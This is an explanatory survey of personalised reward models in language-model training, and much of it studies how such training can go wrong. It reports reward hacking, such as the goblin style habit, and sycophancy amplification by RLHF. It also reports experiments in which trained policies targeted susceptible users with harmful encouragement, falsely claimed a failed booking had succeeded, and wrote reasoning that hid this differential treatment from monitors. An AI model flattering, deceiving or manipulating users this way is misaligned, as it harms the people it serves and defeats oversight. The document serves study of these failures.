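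Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails them. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet. The argument is fairly strong for programming, where broken code soon causes visible trouble, but much weaker for personal advice, since many users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

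### A style reward that affected other users

A later case at OpenAI bears directly on personalisation, although it did not involve users' reactions. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for that playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins, and that it did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

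Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common in them as in other answers. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy style, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that style. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' answers as training examples reinforced the habit.

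OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but rewarding constant reassurance for users who want it could likewise make a model reassure people who never asked for it.

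### Warning signs and safeguards

These cases support several precautions, though the companies tested some of them more thoroughly than others.

| Warning sign | Safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase or habit suddenly becomes common | Track phrases, questions, emojis and edits in every version | Revealed hacks at Meta and Cursor, but developers must know what to count |
| The reward rises on one set of prompts and falls on another | Limit the gain per version and score answers on separate data | Engagement recovered under Meta's 65% ceiling, without a comparison group |
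| Helpfulness falls as the weight on reactions rises | Try several weights, or reward reactions only for helpful answers | A lower weight reduced the loss at Meta, which did not test the constraint |
| The model attempts less difficult work | Penalise failed calls and monitor how often the model acts | Cursor reports that changing the reward stabilised editing |
| Users approve but expert testers object | Let concerns about behaviour block a release | OpenAI promised this after the GPT-4o update |
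| A style appears where nobody chose it | Test answers with and without the style's instructions | Showed OpenAI how the goblins had spread |

Developers should decide whether to release a model using a different measure from the one used to train it. To check for flattery, for example, a developer could ask the model to assess plans with known faults and count how often it points them out, a score that users' approval cannot raise. Among the measures taken from live use in these cases, Cursor's check on whether edits remain in place comes closest to testing usefulness.

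Reward models also need regular retraining. One that Meta trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that month's batch but only 57.5% accurate on December's. A policy that keeps training against an old reward model may improve its score while users' preferences change.

Monitoring would be harder with personal rewards. Meta could detect the rise in goodbyes because it had a million answers from each version. Someone who received 50 answers a month would see "bye" once or twice a month instead of about once every three months, which is too small a change to notice reliably. A developer could look for the same change across many users' models, but that would miss a model that had learned to exploit one person's particular weakness.

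## When the reward favours flattery or manipulation

People who reward answers that suit them may also reward answers that agree with their beliefs, even false ones. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and suspected that user ratings had pushed the model towards flattery in this way. That single case could not show when training makes the problem worse, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions mathematically. The paper studies the clearest form of sycophancy, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one of its prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can.

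### How training amplifies agreement

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues proved that, at the optimum of the usual training objective, the share of agreeing answers changes by:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov and Z are both calculated over answers from the starting policy. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than corrections do, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all answers. The original formula uses β for the inverse of the KL strength, so a large β in that formula means strong training. Training therefore raises agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting policy's high-reward answers. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding agreement, for example when a reward model favours a warm tone and agreeing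 answers are usually warmer.

The new share of agreeing answers follows from two averages:

new share = p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Here p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. Suppose all corrections get the same score and all agreeing answers score 0.5 higher. Then m₁ is exp(0.5/β) times m₀, or about 7.4 times at β = 0.25. This raises a starting share of 30% to 76%, but a starting share of 1% to only 7%.

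| β | Agreement starts at 30% | Agreement starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change contains the factor p(1 − p), so a starting policy that is confident of the facts changes little. But the last row shows that at β = 0.1, even a policy that initially agreed once in 100 times ends up agreeing more than half the time.

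When training is weak, the direction of change depends on the average reward for each type of answer. When it is strong, a few extreme scores can matter more, and a developer who compared only the averages would miss their effect. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 1.5. Corrections then average 0.5 and agreeing answers 0.15. From a starting share of 30%, agreement falls to 26% at β = 1 but rises to 71% at β = 0.25, because the stronger training makes the charming answers much more likely.

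Best-of-N selection can amplify agreement too. If agreeing answers make up 30% of drafts and always outscore corrections, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four drafts are corrections. The probability that it returns an agreeing answer is therefore 1 − 0.7⁴, again about 76%.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues traced the reward gap to the people who compare answers. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the average reward gap across all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to people choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time, so a fairly mild bias is enough to produce the rise from 30% to 76%.

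The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win is an unreliable substitute for the average log-odds. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time in four-fifths of pairs, but only 2% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreeing answers win 56% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds is −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction. Real choices also depart from the Bradley-Terry model, and the researchers give an example where the average log-odds favours agreement but the fitted reward favours correction.

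People may favour an agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. An outside rater who doesn't share the user's belief about muscle has less reason to reward a wrong answer about it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that judgements from prompt writers produce more sycophantic rewards than judgements from independent raters. They did not test this, but it matters for personal rewards, which rely mainly on users' judgements of answers to their own questions.

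To find out how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection increased agreement as N grew, and on the others it decreased it.

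The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but on a substantial minority it favoured answers that supported the user instead. Tone may explain part of the measured gap, because instructing a model to support the user can also make its answers more encouraging or assertive. Companies often use larger reward models, which may detect factual corrections more reliably.

### How far human preferences reward flattery

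Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreeable answers does not by itself show a preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, separates agreement from flattery. It uses a language model to grade each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader flags agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim needed correction. It matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test answers.

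The researchers applied the grader to human choices from the Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' judgements.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

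Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, it reached about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

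These figures undermine the broad claim that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery. The data may still be unsafe to train on, because training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If the same preference applied to false beliefs, the reward gap would be about 0.36, and training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by roughly 35. For Community Alignment, the multiplier would be 2.7. This is only an illustration, because the preference clearly varies with the type of claim. The Meta researchers also did not train a model on these choices.

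Averages also don't describe individuals well. The preference for validating answers was stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A personal reward for such a user would include that preference at full strength, because other people's choices would not dilute it as they would in a pooled reward.

Written rubrics can introduce a similar bias without any human choices. The researchers had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers used GRPO to train one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

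After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.89%, so about two of those points came from emphasising the values. The difference was 0.34 points at step 10 and was still growing at the end. However, the researchers had chosen values likely to produce this result. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

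The largest effect in the study came from showing models a profile of the user, not from reward training. The researchers gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile directly before a question designed to invite false agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the user's own profile from the question, the increase shrank to 2.42 points.

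This experiment concerns context given to a model at the time of use, so it is not evidence that personal rewards teach sycophancy. But many systems with a personal reward also give the policy a profile. If such a system flatters its users, the developer should test it without the profile before blaming the reward. The experiment's profiles and questions were synthetic and designed to fit each other, which probably makes the effect larger than in ordinary use.

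### Singling out susceptible users

Flattery becomes more dangerous when a policy can tell who will reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback that stood in for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly collected new conversations and trained the policy on the best- and worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that does not need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

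| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful temptation | Support for giving in to it | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about a harmful act, such as trying smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
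| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded harmful answers. The researchers considered this unrealistic for conversations about temptations, since many people would rate an honest warning highly. They therefore made only some users susceptible and gave each user a short background. Some backgrounds implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while others implied that the user made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the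 backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

The formula for the best policy helps to explain why such a small group matters. Training optimises the answers to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the user's background. Suppose that agreeing with a harmful plan raises the reward by 0.5 for the susceptible 2% of users and lowers it by 0.5 for everyone else, that β = 0.25, and that the model agrees 30% of the time before training. If the policy cannot tell the users apart, agreeing changes the reward by −0.48 on average, and the policy learns to agree only 6% of the time. If it can tell them apart, it learns to agree 76% of the time with susceptible users and 5% of the time with the rest. Its overall rate of agreement still falls from 30% to 7%, so the average makes training look very successful even though the model now agrees with susceptible users more than twice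 as often.

Feedback from users is riskier in one respect than feedback from paid annotators. A policy usually has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. A personal reward removes that protection by design. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained adapter, though they did not test this.

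Standard precautions worked poorly:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. Harmful behaviour remained common even when these made up 75% of the data. The trained models did score better on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering the training data.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
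- **Testing for sycophancy and toxicity.** Public benchmarks often showed little change after training, even when all users had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% had done so, the benchmarks showed no difference from the original model.

The filter failed partly because the policy could learn from borderline conversations that the filter didn't remove. In the conversations about temptations and politics, each remaining example looked acceptable by itself, but together they still moved the policy in a harmful direction.

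Reading the model's reasoning did not fully solve the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) later rewarded a model for agreeing with the delusional ideas of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptics. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely explained the difference in treatment. When they instead automatically improved the model's written instructions, the instructions described the strategy openly, and deleting those lines reduced the behaviour.

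These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that their feedback is plausible only for a minority of people in some of the situations. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such a minority, but they do not measure how large it is. The researchers also note that repeating the experiment with real people would raise ethical problems.

### Rewards that can be raised by changing the user

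In the cases so far, the policy learned to exploit user preferences that stayed fixed, but a policy could also earn more reward by changing those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on the user's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. The total reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises total reward over three or more steps therefore converts him, although he would have objected at the start. Once converted, Bob approves of what happened, so his ratings show no sign of a problem.

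Judging everything by the user's original preferences is an obvious remedy, but it can also fail. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose reward model learns one patient's preferences at the start and never changes. If the patient approves of unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. Retraining the reward model may not help, because a patient whom the chatbot has kept in the same state of mind may express the same preferences again.

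Rewarding a system for satisfying a user's original preferences can also lead it to change the user. In another example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant motivates him to become one, it satisfies his original wish, but he then hates the life he has chosen.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and found a flaw in each. The table shows six of them.

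| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Objections from before the change count for nothing |
| The user at the start | Old preferences become fixed, or the system changes the user to satisfy them |
| The user now, with no regard for later steps | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
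| The user as they would have been without the system | The system cannot help the user to improve on that path, and unwanted influence is still possible |
| Every version of the user that the system could produce | The only acceptable action may be to do nothing |

A personal reward fitted once resembles the rule based on the user's initial preferences, while one updated after every conversation moves closer to the rules based on later judgements. Neither schedule avoids the problem. Carroll and colleagues do not conclude that all influence is bad, since teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. They also observe that people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

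Most of the training methods described so far score one answer at a time, which gives a policy little chance to learn to persuade someone gradually. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two steps. This may change as methods for training over long conversations improve. Short-term influence is already possible, as Wan and colleagues showed with a simulated teacher.

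A personal reward could also narrow someone's views without persuading them of anything new. Suppose a reader prefers articles from their own political side 70% of the time. If a model initially showed both sides equally often, training at β = 0.1 would make it show the reader's own side 99.98% of the time. The reader would rarely see an alternative, so their later choices would give almost no evidence about whether their views had softened. A developer could reduce this risk by regularly including answers that the personal reward did not select and recording how the user responds.

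Williams and colleagues warn that a highly personalised echo chamber could look the same as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. The cue would be the user's profile, so an auditor without that profile would see nothing unusual. These studies describe how narrowing could happen, but none measured changes in real people's views.

### Penalising agreement and moving the problem

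For false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

With a constant reward gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and agreement stays at its starting rate of 30% instead of rising to 76%. In the earlier example with a few charming answers, the penalty at β = 0.25 is 0.43, even though the average reward favours correction. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training produces. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so a user's preferences on length or tone keep their effect on other prompts.

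The formula gives a different λ for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also propose a single penalty for all such prompts. They did not test either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. To use such a penalty, a developer must know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. A response can support a belief through selective framing without stating it, and a policy may learn to exploit whatever the detector misses.

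The penalty can meet its guarantee and still leave users worse informed. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, corrects it 60% of the time, and gives vague praise that avoids the question the other 10%. Corrections score 0, vague praise 0.3 and agreement 0.5. The detector doesn't count vague praise as agreement.

| | Starting policy | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
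|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Gives vague praise | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| Corrects the belief | 60% | 19% | 45% |

The penalty, about 0.43 at β = 0.25, works as intended on agreement. But vague praise gets a higher reward than correction, so it takes much of the share that agreement would have gained, and the policy still corrects the user less often than before training.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this kind of failure in the title of their paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, and demonstrated it with a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. With the 8-point penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from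 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have seen no problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

This is likely because the model could save tokens by dropping expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to favour a confident tone. Removing one source of reward left the reward for sounding confident in place.

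Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour taking the person's side, since explaining why someone is wrong takes longer. In the training experiment, however, the penalty produced no statistically significant change in how often the model gave in to users.

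Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss the shift. The researchers proved that a corrected reward model can have the same scores on a fixed set of answers but lead to a clean success, a new bias or a loss of quality, depending on the policy it trains. The fixed set may contain few of the confident, unqualified answers that the policy later learns to produce. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the set would not solve this.

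Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. Good results on these traits don't show that others are unaffected, so a personal reward would also need checks for the particular weaknesses its user might have. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

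## Testing whether a personal reward works

A personal reward can fail in three ways. The reward model may misjudge which answers the user prefers, training on the reward may not improve the policy's answers, or the user may approve of answers that don't serve them well.

| Question | Common test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model rank answers as the user would? | Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | Errors on answers unlike those in the pairs |
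| Does the policy write better answers with the reward? | Similarity to the user's own text, or a judge's preference | Errors that the judge and the reward share |
| Is the user better served? | Blind choices by the user | Flattery, and harm that appears later |

Researchers most often report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs not used to fit the reward model in which the model scores the user's choice higher. Recent studies suggest that high ranking accuracy is weak evidence that training on the reward will improve the policy.

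### From ranking answers to steering a policy

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether reward models that rank pairs of responses accurately also guide a policy well. They used reward-guided decoding because they considered training a policy for each user too compute-intensive and best-of-N too slow. They compared several personal rewards, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and variational preference learning, with a pooled reward.

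Their measure, policy accuracy, uses the formula that guides decoding. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the user's choice gets the higher total:

total = sum over the answer's tokens of (ln π(token) + λ · reward for the token)

Here λ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose the log-probabilities add up to −40 for the answer the user chose and −36 for the one they rejected, while the rewards add up to 2 and 1. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but with λ = 1 the totals are −38 and −35, so the steered policy still scores the rejected answer higher. With λ = 5 the totals are −30 and −31, so the chosen answer scores higher. The researchers tuned λ for each reward model, so a poorly chosen λ is unlikely to explain their results.

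The first dataset contains choices between Reddit summaries, with simple two-way differences in style between users. Ten users provided the data for the shared parts of each model, and 31 new users had about 100 choices each. These are the results with the largest policy, which had 1.7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | Does not support this kind of decoding |
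| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward | – | 64.6% |

LoRe clearly beat the pooled reward on both measures. Every other reward in the table that could steer the policy made it rank the pairs worse than it did with no reward.

Across three policy sizes, Kendall's τ between the two measures was only 0.08 to 0.31. τ is the share of method pairs ranked in the same order by both measures, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a developer who used ranking accuracy to choose between two methods would pick the better one for steering 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

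On PRISM's real choices, the pooled reward had the highest ranking accuracy, 77.9%. The best personal reward, PReF, reached 74.3% and the worst 52.8%. However, this comparison used one test pair for each of 139 new users, so each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. When Rezk and colleagues used all the test pairs, the pooled reward scored 64.5% and PReF 62.7%, which halved the pooled reward's lead.

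Ranking accuracy also predicted steering poorly here, with τ between 0.17 and 0.29. Variational preference learning ranked pairs far less accurately than the pooled reward in the 139-pair test, but its policy accuracy was about the same, at 64% to 66%. PReF's policy accuracy was lower, at 57% to 59%.

The personal methods could still work on PRISM despite these results. PReF needs overlapping judgements, which PRISM lacks, and the researchers had to modify it to score single answers. They also trained LoRe without the existing reward model its designers had built on. But the results cast doubt on LoRe's reported 10-point lead over a pooled reward on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues could not reproduce that lead with the published code and trace the problem to how the code prepared the data.

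### Comparing answers with what the user wrote

Policy accuracy still concerns existing answers. To test newly written answers, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of titles and abstracts from research papers. The policy reads an abstract and writes a title, which the researchers compare with the author's title using ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. If the author's title has five words, the policy's has four, and they share three, the usual version of the score is 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or about 67 out of 100.

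| Method, with a 7-billion-parameter policy | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6% | 37.6 |

The pooled reward was 19 points more accurate than LoRe at ranking pairs, but the two led to equally good titles. The alternating version of LoRe, which updates the user weights and the shared model in turn, ranked pairs as well as the pooled reward but led to worse titles. Across all methods, neither ranking accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1.

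In policies with at least 3 billion parameters, putting eight of the user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any reward, especially when the system retrieved examples relevant to the new abstract. Rezk and colleagues therefore recommend prompting with retrieved examples at these sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best rewards scored 45.5, compared with 44.0 for retrieved examples.

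That advice goes further than the evidence. The largest policy had 7 billion parameters, and the study tested reward-guided decoding but not training a policy on the rewards. Titles are also an unusual test of taste. Retrieved titles contain an author's technical terms, so some of the gain in shared words may come from vocabulary rather than taste. In the preference pairs, the rejected title came from a different paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model could often identify the right title from its subject without learning anything about the author. This may be why the pooled reward reached 85%.

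*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, a later paper, supports the same conclusion with a different selection method. It compares six personal reward methods, each choosing among 64 drafts. Variational preference learning was the strongest, but a ranker that used only the user's past text, with no preference pairs, matched it on all three datasets.

But examples in a prompt do not help every model. When Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model three retrieved examples of a user's choices and asked it to predict the user's next one, it did little better than chance. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and newer models learn more from examples, so a fair comparison with prompting should use a current model.

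### When a reward model judges its own answers

Some studies steer a policy with a reward model and then use the same reward model to check whether the answers improved. This evaluation is circular because answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly are counted as successes.

Rezk and colleagues ran such a test to show the effect. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had steered above ordinary ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was only half a point higher. GenARM, another non-personal method, won 99.8% of its own comparisons, although its titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 score than ordinary ones. Among the personal rewards, the alternating version of LoRe won 96.3%, although its titles' ROUGE-1 score was more than four points lower.

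A reward model with no information could pass a test like this. If its scores are random and it picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, that draft will outscore a new 17th draft 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time.

The problem also arises when a language model stands in for the user. In one experiment in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), the same model provides the training feedback and judges which answers win. A high win rate can then show that the policy has learned that model's preferences, but not that a person would like its answers. PReF's 80% win rate after ten choices has the same weakness, because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the answers.

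A second language model is useful as a judge only if it does not share the first model's errors. Zhang and colleagues compared how five models wrote personalised answers with how they judged them. Models that mentioned the user's traits more often in their answers also gave such mentions more credit when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. All five models rated personalised answers higher than the human annotators did.

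### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers, each to a different user's question about the arts, lifestyle or society. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to follow the user's rubric and another to avoid it. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for following the rubric and the second about 1.5. The answers that avoided the rubric were also a little less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, so the pairs do not completely isolate personal taste.

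Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score in any subject, 75.94%. It scored 98% to 99% when the researchers gave it the user's profile and correct rubric. In the main test, general-purpose reward models did not see the profile, so their scores measure how often a judge who knows nothing about the user still prefers the answer written for that user. The gap of more than 20 points is the most that information about the user could add.

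Adding the raw profile, a list of up to ten past questions and their background, reduced the accuracy of general-purpose reward models. The researchers then trained a separate model to infer a rubric for the new question from the profile. With this rubric, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. For reward models fine-tuned for personalisation, profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but often reduced it with a 3-billion-parameter one.

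The researchers also call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. To test this, they used six general-purpose reward models to improve a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, first with best-of-16 and then with PPO. A larger language model judged the new answers against the users' rubrics. The researchers compared the resulting order of the reward models with their order on the benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

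ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, a random order would score at least this high about 33% of the time for best-of-16 and 25% for PPO, so this is weak support for the claim. Each model's accuracy is fairly precise because it is measured on hundreds of pairs per subject, but adding more pairs would not make up for the small number of models.

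One model, the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2, had a large effect on the result. It came last on the benchmark but second in both tests of the policy. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, so the benchmark might be useful with a larger sample. It also did better than two older personal benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

The PPO test also had no KL penalty. Two of the six reward models produced policies that were worse on average than the untrained one, and one policy's score on arts questions fell from 0.123 to 0.007. The ranking may partly reflect which reward models work best without this penalty, a setup few developers would use.

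### Unusual tastes and scarce data

A reward model can have high average accuracy and still fail for one user. If it is 85% accurate for each of seven users and 33% accurate for an eighth, its average accuracy is still 78.5%.

Dong and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing eight methods on three datasets. They counted someone as a minority user if that person agreed with the majority less than half the time. In one synthetic dataset, one of the eight users agreed with the majority 33% of the time. A pooled reward did not preserve this user's preferences, but a separate reward model trained only on the user's own choices did. A shared model with a vector for each user had the best average accuracy, up to 6% above the separate models, so a developer who compared averages would have chosen it even though it only partly preserved the minority user's preferences.

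Separate models need a lot of data, so the researchers also tested each method with only 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a new user. GPO, the method that learns from many users how to adapt to another, was nearly as accurate as a separate model trained on the user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was hardly better than using a pooled reward. However, the simulated users were perfectly consistent, and even 30 pairs is about twice what the average new PRISM user provided in Rezk and colleagues' study.

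Dong and colleagues suggest checking how much personalisation could improve accuracy before attempting it. The most it can add is the gap between a pooled reward's accuracy and the user's own consistency. If someone picks their usual favourite 90% of the time and a pooled reward already predicts 85% of their choices, a personal reward can add at most 5 percentage points. On the Reddit summaries, the majority's choices matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time, and most methods performed about equally well.

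The same study also found that safety and reasoning got worse while predictions of users' choices improved, so ranking accuracy did not reveal these losses.

### A blind test with real users

The strongest evidence on whether people prefer a personalised model comes from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues trained one policy on PRISM's pooled choices with DPO and another with P-RLHF, which adds a learned vector for each user. In a blind test, 530 participants compared these policies with the unmodified model and a version whose prompt described the user.

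| Version | First choice after the opening answer | Rating out of 100, relative to the unmodified model | Weekly price people would pay, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on personal preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised through the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

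Training on people's preferences helped, but most of the gain came from the pooled data. The personalised policy scored only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. When participants' first choice was one of these two policies, they picked the personalised one about 53% of the time, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Neither policy used a separate reward model, so the result applies to training on personal preferences in general.

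Kirk and colleagues offer two explanations for the small difference. People may share more preferences than expected, or the pooled policy may already adapt to individuals because different people ask about different things. The 1.46-point difference is also an average, so some participants may have benefited much more than others.

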